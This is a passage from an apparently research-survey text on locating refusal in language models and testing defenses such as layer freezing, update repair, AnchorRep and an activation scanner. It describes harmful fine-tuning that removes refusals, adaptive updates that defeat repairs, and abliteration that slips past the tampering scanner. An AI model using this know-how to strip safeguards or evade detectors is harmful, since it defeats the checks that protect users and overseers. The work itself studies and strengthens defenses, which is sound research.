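| SafeNeuron | 28.5% | 31.8% | 10.5% |
| Wanda | 36.8% | 40.0% | 7.5% |
| SNIP | 37.6% | 42.8% | 9.8% |
| ESI | 59.1% | 56.3% | 24.2% |

SafeNeuron has the smallest effect of the four methods in both Llama models but a larger effect than Wanda and SNIP in Qwen, so the best method for one family may not be the best for another. The test favors ESI because ESI predicts the effect of small changes, while the other scores predict the effect of removing a weight.

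The methods also locate safety weights in different parts of the model. Zhao and colleagues found 77% of the safety neurons of Llama 2 7B Chat in attention, and disabling those in the first ten layers broke refusal almost completely. Qi and colleagues found safety weights in attention value matrices and MLPs in the middle layers of ordinary models, and in late MLP experts in mixture-of-experts models. Yi and colleagues report finding similar neurons with different scores after their amplification step, but they searched LoRA weights trained on one Llama model.

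A developer therefore can't assume that a region found in one study is the right one to protect in another model. A method that works in one study may also fail in another. Zhao and colleagues reduced attack success in Llama 3 8B from 65.5% to 2.0% by training only its safety neurons. When Behrouzi and colleagues tested this method against other attacks, attack success fell from 54% to 24% in Llama 3.2 3B but rose from 65% to 82% in Qwen3 4B.

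Copying a selection of neurons is more reliable between a model and its own descendants, because they share the same neuron numbering. Behrouzi and colleagues selected neurons in ten instruction-tuned models and retrained the same neurons in a fine-tuned descendant of each. The average attack success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.8%. This shows that the copied selections were usable, though retraining other neurons might also have worked.

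Within a single model, a defender could account for differences between datasets by protecting every weight that any of them selects. For SNIP in Llama 2 7B, the limits above imply that all ten top-1% regions together cover at most 2.8% of the weights. But Wei and colleagues found that freezing far more weights didn't keep Llama 2 7B Chat safe. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, attack success was 94%, whether they froze no weights or the 48% with the highest safety scores. With 67% frozen, it was still 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. If so, finding a more stable region would not be enough to protect refusal.

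## Freezing the layers that carry refusal in six models

Wei and colleagues could not keep Llama 2 7B Chat safe by freezing individual weights. A coarser defense is to freeze whole layers. In 2025, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposed a version called safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT). A developer uses the SafeLayer search to find a run of middle layers, then freezes them during later fine-tuning and trains only the other layers on the new task.

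*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* places the safety layers at 6–12 in Llama 3 8B, 6–14 in Llama 2 7B, 6–11 in the first Gemma 2B and 11–15 in Microsoft's Phi-3 mini. Models fine-tuned with those layers frozen gave far fewer harmful answers than fully fine-tuned models and did about as well on the new task. A later group could not reproduce the exact boundaries, but *Surgery* (2026) reviews several methods for finding safety-critical layers and concludes that most point to early and middle layers.

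*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether freezing the layers that carry refusal still works when someone fine-tunes a model on harmful examples. Freezing helps some of the six models tested when there are few examples, but it fails in all six at 100 examples. The defense is only an option for a company that runs the fine-tuning itself, for instance as a paid service, because anyone who has the weights can unfreeze them.

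### Harmful requests remain recognizable

The six models are Llama 3.1 8B, the DPO checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and 13B, Qwen2.5 14B, and 01.AI's Yi 1.5 9B. The researchers used LoRA to train each model on up to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and repeated every run with three random seeds. Training on 100 examples reduced refusals of AdvBench requests from 91–100% to at most 6%. The researchers left out Mistral 7B because it initially refused only 16–18% of the requests.

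A reply counts as a refusal if it opens with a stock phrase and is coherent. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful text, separately judges whether the reply is unsafe, and the two measures often disagree.

Harmful fine-tuning did not erase the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each original model's internal states and applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model. It still ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 75–99% of the time, depending on the model and layer. But fine-tuning shifted the scores, and in about two thirds of the cases the classifier's original cutoff was right no more than 60% of the time. For example, if harmful prompts used to score 3 and harmless ones −1, and fine-tuning lowers every score by 4, harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, but none score above a cutoff of 0.

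*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) found a similar split in a 3B and a 7B model. After fine-tuning, a classifier for harmful requests still scored 0.98 in both models, but the score of a second classifier, trained to predict whether the model would refuse, collapsed.

However, the surviving difference provides little information about safety training. In three base models without it, a classifier ranked the same prompts correctly 91–94% of the time, compared with 95–98% in their post-trained descendants. Even a classifier that only counted the words in each prompt reached 83–85%. Models mostly learn to recognize harmful requests during pretraining, and they can keep that ability while losing the tendency to refuse.

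### The depth at which refusal returns

Lee and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text to find out where refusal breaks down. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's entire internal state with the original's, both for the prompt and for every token of the reply. This is equivalent to one of Zhou's hybrids, with original early layers and fine-tuned late ones, except that here the hybrid generates a full reply.

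Refusal comes back abruptly as the replacement moves to later layers. In Llama, replacing the state at layer 12 restored 0–5% of refusals, and replacing it at layer 15 restored 77–91%. The researchers define the recovery depth as the first tested layer where replacing the state produces at least half the refusal rate that replacing it at the last layer does.

Two controls support this interpretation. States from a harmless prompt restored at most 10% of refusals at any layer, so inserting states from another prompt doesn't by itself make the model refuse. States from a different harmful prompt restored about half of refusals in the middle layers and nearly all at layer 27. By that layer, the state seems to carry a general disposition to refuse, regardless of the request.

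With 100 harmful examples, the recovery depth is about halfway through Llama, Tülu 3 and both OLMo models (47–53%), 65% of the way through Qwen and 81% of the way through Yi. The two OLMo models have similar relative recovery depths despite having 32 and 40 layers, which hints at a family trait. But Qwen2.5 14B and Yi have the most layers of the six, with 48 each, so the number of layers could explain the difference as well as family does. Testing a Qwen model with fewer layers would help separate the two explanations. The Llama result fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that the refusal decision is largely settled by layer 16.

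The recovery depth depends on the attack as well as the model. In Llama, it was layer 12 after training on 5 harmful examples and an average of layer 17 after 100. It increased in the other five models too, then stayed the same between 50 and 100 examples. These estimates are coarse because the researchers tested only eight layers per model, three to five layers apart.

The recovery depth also does not match other measures of where refusal is located. As the number of examples rose from 50 to 100, the weight update moved toward later layers in all four models examined, but the recovery depth did not change. The last layers that add to the refusal direction were above the recovery depth in two models and below it in two.

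### Freezing up to the recovery depth

Restoring a model's original early layers can bring back refusal, but freezing those layers during training did not preserve it. Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to roughly the recovery depth and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples. The refusal rate ended at 3% or less in all six models, no better than without the freeze. The table gives the recovery layer and the share of replies that Llama Guard judged unsafe, with ranges over the three runs. Layers are numbered from 0.

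| Model | Layers | Recovery layer, no freeze | Frozen layers | Recovery layer, with freeze | Unsafe, no freeze | Unsafe, with freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 15 | 0–17 | 27–28 | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 32 | 15 | 0–15 | 17 | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 15–18 | 0–16 | 18 | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 40 | 19 | 0–20 | 22–23 | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 31 | 0–31 | 35–40 | 92–98% | 65–84% |
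| Yi 1.5 9B | 48 | 36–40 | 0–39 | 43 | 87–96% | 70–86% |

The attacker needs no special skill to get around the freeze. Ordinary training on the remaining layers is enough.

The toy network from the first section shows how patching and freezing can give such different results. Suppose harmful fine-tuning lowers the output weight of the layer 1 head from 1 back to 0. The network complies, and inserting the original state after layer 1 restores refusal, so a defender freezes layer 1. Training can then lower the layer 2 neuron's output weight from 8 to 2 instead. The network complies again, because "Sorry" now has a logit of 1 and "Sure" has a logit of 2, and only the original state after layer 2 restores refusal. Patching tests the late layers produced by one round of training, but training with the early layers frozen produces different late layers.

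In Llama, the damage moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Part of any such move is guaranteed, because the frozen layers are identical in the two models. Replacing their states changes nothing, so if refusal is gone, it can only return above the boundary. Only the distance is informative, and it was about ten layers in Llama and two in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 7B. In one of the three OLMo 2 7B runs and two of the three Yi runs, the recovery layer was already just above the boundary without a freeze, so those runs are weak evidence of relocation.

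Lee and colleagues varied the boundary only in Llama. With layers 0–5 frozen, the recovery layer stayed at 15, so the damage isn't simply in the first trainable layers. With layers 0–23 frozen, the recovery layer was 29 or 30. They also reversed the replacement, inserting states from the model trained with layers 0–17 frozen into the original Llama. Refusal fell from 93–95% to zero at layers 28, 30 and 31. States from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left refusal at 70–85%.

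The method of freezing doesn't explain the loss of refusal either. The researchers repeated the Llama test with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, and refusal still ended at 0–1%. They then froze the exact layer ranges published for SPPFT in the four models those ranges came from. Refusal fell from 93–100% before training to 0–19% after. The published range didn't clearly beat freezing the same number of higher layers in any of the four models. Refusal after training was highest in Gemma, at 12–19% compared with 1–9% when no layers were frozen, but freezing the higher layers gave 4–15%.

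This doesn't refute the original SPPFT results, because the training data differ. Lee and colleagues write that the earlier tests used backdoor data (which plants a hidden trigger) or ordinary instructions, although a university seminar summary of *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* also lists an attack with harmful data. Freezing the published layer ranges did not reliably protect the models against the 100 harmful examples used here.

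Another weakness of freezing only middle layers is that training can still change the first layers. When the researchers trained only the first four layers, refusal fell to 0–32% in all six models, and 50–95% of replies were unsafe. All four published SPPFT ranges leave at least the first six layers unfrozen.

### Why OLMo 2 resists longer

The models differ most when nearly everything is frozen. With only the last layer trainable, refusal was 11% or less in Llama, Tülu 3, Qwen and Yi. It was 66–73% in OLMo 2 7B and 90–96% in OLMo 2 13B, which gave no unsafe replies. Leaving only the first layer trainable protected both OLMo models less, so the position of the trainable layer matters as well as the small number of trainable weights.

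Output normalization could explain this, though Lee and colleagues did not test it. The LoRA training changed only attention matrices, so in OLMo 2 it could change the direction of the last layer's attention output but not make it much larger. The other four models have no such limit. Post-training is a less likely explanation, since the Allen Institute for AI also made Tülu 3, with SFT and DPO, and Tülu 3 did not resist. A simple test would be to train the normalization gains along with attention in OLMo 2's last layer. If refusal then collapsed, that would show that normalization had prevented the collapse before.

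Refusal rate alone is a poor measure of whether the freeze worked. With one trainable layer, Qwen refused only 7–10% of requests, but Llama Guard classified just 0–3% of its replies as unsafe, compared with 45–62% of Llama's. The freeze failed in both models if success means refusing requests, but it worked in Qwen if success means avoiding unsafe replies.

### Where the freeze helps

In the main test, 30% of replies across the six models were neither stock refusals nor unsafe after the freeze, up from 7% without it. Two thirds of that 30% contained a legal or ethical warning. When asked for a program to steal a company's data, for example, Llama replied only that such a program is highly illegal and unethical. Liu and colleagues saw a similar change in Qwen3-4B when they disabled its refusal neurons.

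Such replies made up 54% of the total in OLMo 2 13B but 9% in Llama. Refusal was near zero in all six models, but that result alone hides this difference. The freeze was close to useless for Llama at 100 examples, while it prevented a good part of the harm in OLMo 2 13B. Even in OLMo 2 13B, between 23% and 63% of replies were still unsafe, which no provider could accept.

Freezing the layers also preserves refusal itself when there are fewer harmful examples. The table shows refusal rates in the smaller tests. The control freezes the same number of layers at the other end of the network.

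| Model | Harmful examples | No freeze | Freeze | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

The results for Llama and OLMo 2 7B are good evidence that the location of the frozen layers matters. Yi's results are not, because the control works almost as well as the freeze. Both leave only eight of Yi's 48 layers trainable, and training those eight on ten examples may be too weak to remove refusal. In Qwen, the ranges for the freeze and the control overlap slightly.

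OLMo 2 13B has no row because neither 5 nor 10 examples removed its refusals in this experiment. In the separate runs for measuring recovery depth, 10 examples removed them with all three seeds. The number of examples needed to remove a model's refusals is evidently not very stable across sets of runs.

Llama's protection ends quickly. The freeze still held at 10 harmful examples and had collapsed by 25.

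In a more realistic case, a customer's data contains a few harmful examples by accident. Lee and colleagues trained Llama on 100 examples, 5% of them harmful. The model's refusal rate was 74–92% with the freeze and 0–10% without it. With the freeze, the model still learned its task. Its average loss on held-out answers fell from 1.94 to 1.52–1.56, slightly above the 1.44–1.53 it reached with all layers trainable. When 15% of the examples were harmful, the refusal rate with the freeze dropped to 8–14%.

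I don't think this result means that 5% is safe in general. Five percent of 100 examples is five, the same number that Llama withstood when all the data was harmful. A customer with 10,000 examples and the same percentage would be training on 500 harmful ones. The experiment always used 100 examples, so it doesn't show whether the number or the share of harmful examples matters. Keeping five harmful examples and increasing the harmless ones, then doing the reverse, would answer that question.

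*Safety Anchor* (2026) reports a related failure in defenses that don't freeze layers. After harmful fine-tuning, the average harmfulness score was 71 with no defense, 52 with a defense that constrains parameters and 62 with one that works on gradients. The paper attributes this to redundancy, meaning that many sets of weights can produce the same behavior. If that is right, we would expect the relocation seen in Llama.

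### Removing the two strongest directions of the update

A defender can also repair the weights after fine-tuning. *SLDR* (2026) selects a few layers and adds a correction that is active only under certain conditions. It distinguishes layers that increase refusal when strengthened from layers that reduce it, and uses both kinds. Lee and colleagues tested a simpler repair that doesn't require choosing layers.

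The LoRA updates had rank 16, so singular value decomposition splits the change to each matrix into at most 16 directions, ordered by strength. The repair deletes only the two strongest. The defender needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, but not the training data.

The repair worked well after short training on attention matrices alone. In Tülu 3, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen, refusal returned to 100% in every run where the attack had succeeded. In Llama, it returned to 76–100%. Deleting two random directions never raised refusal above 26%. The repaired models were no more likely than the originals to refuse harmless XSTest requests.

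The random control is too easy to beat, as the researchers acknowledge. On Llama, the top two directions hold almost 69% of the squared change, while two random ones would hold 12.5% on average. Another of their experiments makes it unlikely that the repair works just by undoing most of the update. When they shrank the whole update to less than a fifth of its size without changing its direction, refusal recovered only to 28–70%. Deleting the top two directions restores more refusal while leaving more than half of the update's size, so the choice of directions seems to matter as well as the amount removed.

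Ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair in Llama. On a fixed set of prompts, refusal after the repair was about 95% for the short attention-only runs. When training also changed the MLP matrices, it was 71%. Longer training made matters worse:

| Passes through the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the update | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Share of squared change in the top two directions | 50% | 55% | 59% | 60% | 61% |
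| Refusal after the repair | 85% | 79% | 71% | 41% | 34% |

With more passes, the top two directions held a larger share of the update, but deleting them helped less. The whole update was growing, so the part left after deletion grew even as its share shrank. By a rough calculation from these averages, that part was about three times as large after eight passes as after one. It may be enough to suppress refusal without the top two directions.

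The repair failed when the researchers deliberately trained the model to defeat it, which they had not done in these runs. They spread the harmful change over many directions. Deleting the top two then restored no refusals, and 94–98% of replies remained unsafe.

Removing four directions restored refusal to 98–100% in Llama models trained on mixtures of harmful and harmless data. It is hard to judge how much of the benefit of training these models lose, because two measures disagree. With the smallest repair that worked, they kept 98% of their gain in predicting the correct answers, but only 28% of their gain in word overlap between their own answers and the correct ones. A customer would probably care more about the word overlap.

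*Safety at One Shot* takes the opposite approach and trains the model further. It reports that training on a single safety example can restore a model's safety, no matter how many harmful examples the model was trained on. This repair doesn't require finding where the damage is.

### Five checks for a defense based on location

From these failures, Lee and colleagues derive five checks that a defense should pass before anyone relies on a located region:

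1. Test it against an attacker who knows about it. Both the freeze and the top-two repair ended with no refusals.
2. Report the range in which it works. In Llama, the freeze holds at 5 harmful examples and fails well before 100.
3. Measure the effect on harmless requests. Adding the refusal direction back into a damaged Qwen model raised refusals of harmful requests to 98%, which looks like a full repair, but the model then refused 66% of plainly harmless requests. The original refused none.
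4. Compare it with an equally large intervention that ignores the location. The researchers tried a repair modeled on Safe LoRA, which keeps only the part of an update that lies along the changes made by the original post-training. Against ordinary attacks, it beat shrinking the update by the same amount. Against the two adaptive attacks, shrinking worked just as well.
5. Give the defender a way to tell whether it has worked. A detector based on how the update is spread over its directions flagged only 3 of the 14 cases in which the top-two repair failed on Llama. It caught the deliberately spread updates and missed ten ordinary ones.

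The second and fourth checks seem the most useful to me, because they take few resources and would have exposed the weakness of the published SPPFT ranges early. The evidence for the others is narrower. The detector and all the adaptive attacks on the repair involve only Llama 3.1 8B, and every harmful example in the study comes from one dataset.

The fifth check is also the hardest for freezing to pass. To predict whether freezing will preserve refusal, a provider would need to know how many harmful examples a customer's data contains, and a provider who could count those examples could remove them instead.

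## Defenses and detectors that depend on the choice of layer

Freezing is one of several protections that developers must fit to a model's internals. Others retrain the model's internal states at a chosen layer, or scan a layer for signs that someone has removed the safety training. To use such a method on a new model, a developer can keep the same layer, by number or by relative depth, or keep only the procedure for choosing a layer and rerun it. Some methods involve no choice of layer, so the developer can reuse the training objective unchanged. All three count as generalizing, but each needs different evidence.

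### Pushing internal states away from another model's

GCG, a common jailbreak, searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The search needs the model's weights, but strings found on one open model often work on others. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) try to block these transferred attacks by training the defended model to represent harmful requests differently from a second, frozen model, the anchor.

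Separately trained models don't share neuron numbering, so the researchers compare them with centered kernel alignment (CKA). They record each model's internal state at the last token of N prompts and subtract the average state. The matrix K then holds the dot products between every pair of prompts, and

CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √( tr(K₁K₁) · tr(K₂K₂) )

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. CKA is 1 if the pattern of similarity between prompts is the same in both models, and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. Both matrices are N by N, so the models can have residual streams of different sizes.

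The full training loss has five terms:

L = γ·CKA + α·L_refusal + β·L_coherency + ε·L_KL + δ·L_LM

The first term pushes the two models apart. L_refusal moves harmful prompts toward the refusal direction. L_coherency penalizes movement away from the original states, five times as heavily for harmless prompts as for harmful ones. These three terms act at a single layer, halfway through the model. L_KL keeps the output probabilities on harmless prompts close to the original ones, and L_LM trains the model on written refusals.

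In Mistral 7B, transferred attacks succeeded 36% of the time before training and about 1% after it. In the other four models, they succeeded less than 3% of the time even without the defense, so nearly all the evidence that it blocks transfer comes from Mistral. GCG attacks run directly on the defended Mistral still succeeded 40% of the time, down from 76%.

Pushing the models apart probably isn't what blocks the attacks. When Wertheizer and colleagues removed the CKA term in Mistral by setting γ to 0, transferred attacks still failed every time. Over-refusal, measured by refusals on OR-Bench, rose by 32 points without the term and by 4 with it, but other values of γ gave increases of 76, 51 and 49 points, with no clear trend.

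The CKA term may have been inactive in some runs. According to the paper, a training step typically has one or two harmful prompts, and the comparison needs at least two. With two prompts, CKA is always 1, because subtracting the average leaves two opposite points in any model, so the term would have no effect on training. Elsewhere the paper gives batches of 8 to 16 prompts, so it isn't clear how often this happened. Of the five models, only Mistral had runs that also included harmless prompts in the comparison.

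### One layer earlier or later

The researchers repeated the training at eight depths in each model to test the choice of layer. The table shows, in order, the results one layer before the halfway point, at the halfway point, and one layer after it. Attack success is the highest of three rates, for attacks built on the model itself, on its anchor, and on 18 other models. The last two columns show the change in OR-Bench refusals and the share of garbled replies.

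| Model | Layers | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, defended | Change in refusals, points | Garbled replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 5% | 22 / 2 / 5% | −36 / −28 / −61 | 1 / 1 / 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 77% | 3 / 2 / 3% | +51 / +4 / +16 | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 32 | 6% | 3 / 0 / 4% | +14 / +6 / +8 | 2 / 0 / 1% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 40 | 3% | 2 / 1 / 3% | +7 / +6 / +3 | 0 / 0 / 0% |
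| Phi-3 medium | 40 | 2% | 0 / 0 / 0% | +22 / −1 / +9 | 48 / 0 / 9% |

The most striking result was in Llama 3, where attack success across the three sets of attacks was 13–22% with the target at layer 15 and 0–2% with it at layer 16. The undefended model's rate was 1–5%, so training at layer 15 made Llama 3 more vulnerable, while training at layer 16 changed little.

The failure at layer 15 may also have come from one bad training run. Attack success was at most 6% at layers 12 and 14, so the failure doesn't mark the edge of a usable range. Each result comes from a single run, and runs can differ a lot. At layer 16, nominally the same training lowered OR-Bench refusals by 28 points in this experiment and by 8 points in the main one. Repeating the layer 15 run with several seeds would show whether the failure recurs.

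Qwen seems to tolerate any target layer between 25% and 62.5% of its depth, since attack success never rose above 3%. Attack success was also 3% without a defense, so the result shows only that a badly chosen layer did no harm. This could be because Qwen was trained at a tenth of Phi-3's learning rate for the same number of steps.

In Phi-3, attacks almost never worked, whatever the target's depth, but a target one layer too early garbled nearly half of the replies to harmless prompts. Mistral resisted attacks at all eight depths, but its rate of over-refusal varied. A target at 37.5% of Mistral's depth looks as good as one at 50%, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that only the halfway layer works. However, the results for 37.5% and 62.5% are identical on every measure except attack success, so at least one of them is probably a copying error.

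Choosing a layer by relative depth works somewhat better than using a fixed layer number. The halfway point is layer 16 in three of the models and layer 20 in the other two. In Phi-3, targeting layers 15 and 18 garbled about 35% of replies, so reusing layer 16 would probably have failed.

But the experiment is biased toward the halfway point, because the researchers chose the anchor, loss weights and learning rate for each model with the target at half depth, then kept them for the other depths. In an earlier version of the Mistral experiment, which used different loss weights and another anchor, targets at layers 14 and 15 garbled 53% and 97% of replies, but with the final settings they garbled none. The usable range therefore depends on these settings as well as on the model. A fairer test would retune the settings at every depth.

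The location of the trainable weights seems to matter less than their number. When the researchers trained LoRA adapters only in layers 12–20 of Llama 3, attack success was 31–44%, but it was 0.3% when they used layers 12–19 with four times the rank, which matches the capacity of training every layer. They checked only the second result by hand, but the gap is too large to be explained by that difference in checking.

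Reusing the same layer can fail even between models of equal depth. Wertheizer and colleagues retrained RMU, an older method that alters internal states at layer 7, in Llama 3 and Mistral. Transferred attacks on Mistral still succeeded 34% of the time, about as often as with no defense. But RMU's designers meant it to remove hazardous knowledge, not to stop jailbreaks.

### A scanner for altered safety training

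A company that downloads an open model may want to know whether someone has tampered with the model's refusals. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents AMS, a scanner that looks for such tampering in the model's internal states without generating any replies.

The scanner runs 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as one about building a bomb and one about building a birdhouse. It takes the difference between the average harmful and harmless states as a direction, then measures how far apart the two groups lie along it:

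separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / s

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the groups' average positions along the direction, and s is their pooled standard deviation. Averages of 9 and 1 with a standard deviation of 2 give a separation of 4. The scanner repeats this at layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth and keeps the layer with the largest separation. It does the same for two other contrasts, which cover prompt injection and requests the model should refuse. A separation above 3.5 passes, 2 to 3.5 gives a warning, and anything lower is critical.

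An optional second check compares the model with a clean copy. The two directions must have a cosine similarity above 0.8, and the separation must not differ by more than 20%.

Messenger tested 14 models. The table shows eight of them, with their separation for harmful content and the share of 20 harmful requests they answered.

| Model | Alteration | Separation | Requests answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
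| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | none | 5.67 | 57% | pass |
| Llama 3.1 8B | base model | 0.69 | 75% | critical |
| Dolphin 2.9, from Llama 3 8B | tuned on data without refusals | 1.32 | 95% | critical |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | refusal direction removed | 3.33 | 93% | warning |
| DarkIdol, from Llama 3.1 8B | uncensored fine-tune | 5.45 | 97% | pass |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | none | 4.66 | 5% | pass |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | refusal direction altered | 4.54 | 100% | pass |
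| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | none | 1.39 | 95% | critical |

The thresholds came from these same models, so Messenger also ran a leave-one-out test, setting the thresholds from 13 models and classifying the remaining one. The test gave the expected label for 10 of the 14 models (71%). Labeling every model intact would have been correct for 7. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the test's accuracy runs from about 42% to 92%.

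Two of the scanner's four errors matter less than the others. It rated the altered Llama critical when the expected label was a warning. Mistral's official release failed the scan, but that model answers nearly every harmful request anyway. Used as a simple alarm, the scanner flagged five of the seven base or altered models.

The 14 models come from four families, but nine are Llama models, and Qwen and Mistral have one unaltered model each. The results therefore can't show whether the scanner would detect tampering in Qwen or Mistral.

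### What the scanner misses

DarkIdol passes because the scanner measures only how well a model's internal states separate harmful requests from harmless ones. DarkIdol answers almost all harmful requests, but its separation was at least 4 at every layer between 20% and 90% of its depth. The freezing experiments also showed that a model can still recognize harm when it no longer refuses.

The low scores of the base models are harder to explain. Messenger infers that a model without safety training never learns to separate harmful from harmless requests. But Lee and colleagues' classifiers ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones 91–94% of the time in three base models. If the scores are roughly normal, a separation of 0.69 would give the correct ranking only about 69% of the time. The two studies used different prompts, and a simple difference of averages can also miss information that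 a trained classifier finds, for instance when a few very large entries dominate the internal states.

The altered Gemma escapes detection because of its architecture. The usual way to remove a refusal direction, often called abliteration, edits the weights so that no layer can write along that direction. The learned gains in Gemma's output normalization can partly undo this edit. For example, the output (1, −1) has no component along (1, 1), but gains of 2 and 1 turn it into (2, −1), which has one. The person who altered Gemma reported that the usual edit worked poorly because of the normalization, and used another procedure that eliminated refusals but hardly changed the separation.

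Messenger reports that the comparison with a clean copy catches this Gemma model, but by the stated limits it shouldn't. At the layer the scanner chooses, the similarity is 0.83 and the separation differs by about 15%, so both values pass. In some middle layers, the similarity falls to 0.70, which would fail. The verdict therefore depends on the layer, and the scanner chooses the one that best separates harmful from harmless prompts, not the one that changed most.

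Checking every layer might fix this, but it could also flag legitimate changes. The only intact model in the published comparison is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, tested against itself. Running the check on harmless fine-tunes of Llama and Gemma would show how much similarity usually remains after a legitimate change.

### Spreading refusal over attention heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, avoided choosing a layer. They scored every attention head by how much its output at the last token lies along the refusal direction. When they switched off the 50 highest-scoring of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 heads, the model wrote instructions for poisoning someone's food. The score ignores sign, so it can also select heads that work against refusal, like the one Nguyen and colleagues found in Llama.

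To remedy this, the researchers randomly switch off half of the heads in every layer while training the model to refuse 256 harmful instructions. Refusal fails in about half of the training steps if it depends on a single head, but in only an eighth if any one of three heads is enough, so training favors having backup heads. The researchers apply this to all layers because they think selecting layers would risk fitting the method to one model. They leave every head on for harmless instructions.

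The tests covered Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 7B and Qwen2 7B. Before training, four jailbreaks succeeded 38–100% of the time. After training, they succeeded at most 2% of the time in three of the models and up to 21% of the time in Qwen2 7B. MMLU accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points, and over-refusal hardly changed.

The main results compare each trained model with its original, not with a model trained on the same data with all heads on. The second comparison would show how much of the effect comes from randomly switching heads off. Most of it may, because the training refusals are the model's own replies, so ordinary training on them would teach the model little.

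Spreading refusal over more heads also may not protect it from someone who has the weights. Many heads can write along the same refusal direction, as dozens of components do in Olmo 3, and an attacker could still remove that direction. The method also doesn't switch off any MLP neurons, although MLPs carried most of the refusal in the weight transplants.

### Which kind of generalizing has support

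Evidence for reusing the same layer across models is weakest. AnchorRep's rule of using the layer halfway through the model held in five models, but only with other settings tuned to suit it. The scanner's search chose layer 13 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 33 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B, which are 41% and 79% of the way through, so no single relative depth would match both. Nguyen and colleagues also found in steering experiments that the best layers depend on the model and its training.

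Repeating the search in each model handles such differences only if the search uses the right criterion. The scanner's procedure ran without trouble on Gemma but chose a layer where the alteration was within the limits. Developers should therefore test the whole procedure on altered models from a family that was not used to design it.

The head-switching objective seems the most likely to be reusable, since Huang and colleagues describe one switching rate and one balance between harmful and harmless examples for all four models. AnchorRep also uses the same five-part loss for each model, but its γ ranges from 0.5 to 2.0. Neither group reports defending a Gemma or OLMo model, and these families would be the most useful to test next because of their output normalization. Testing them with every setting from Llama and Qwen unchanged would show whether the objective itself transfers.
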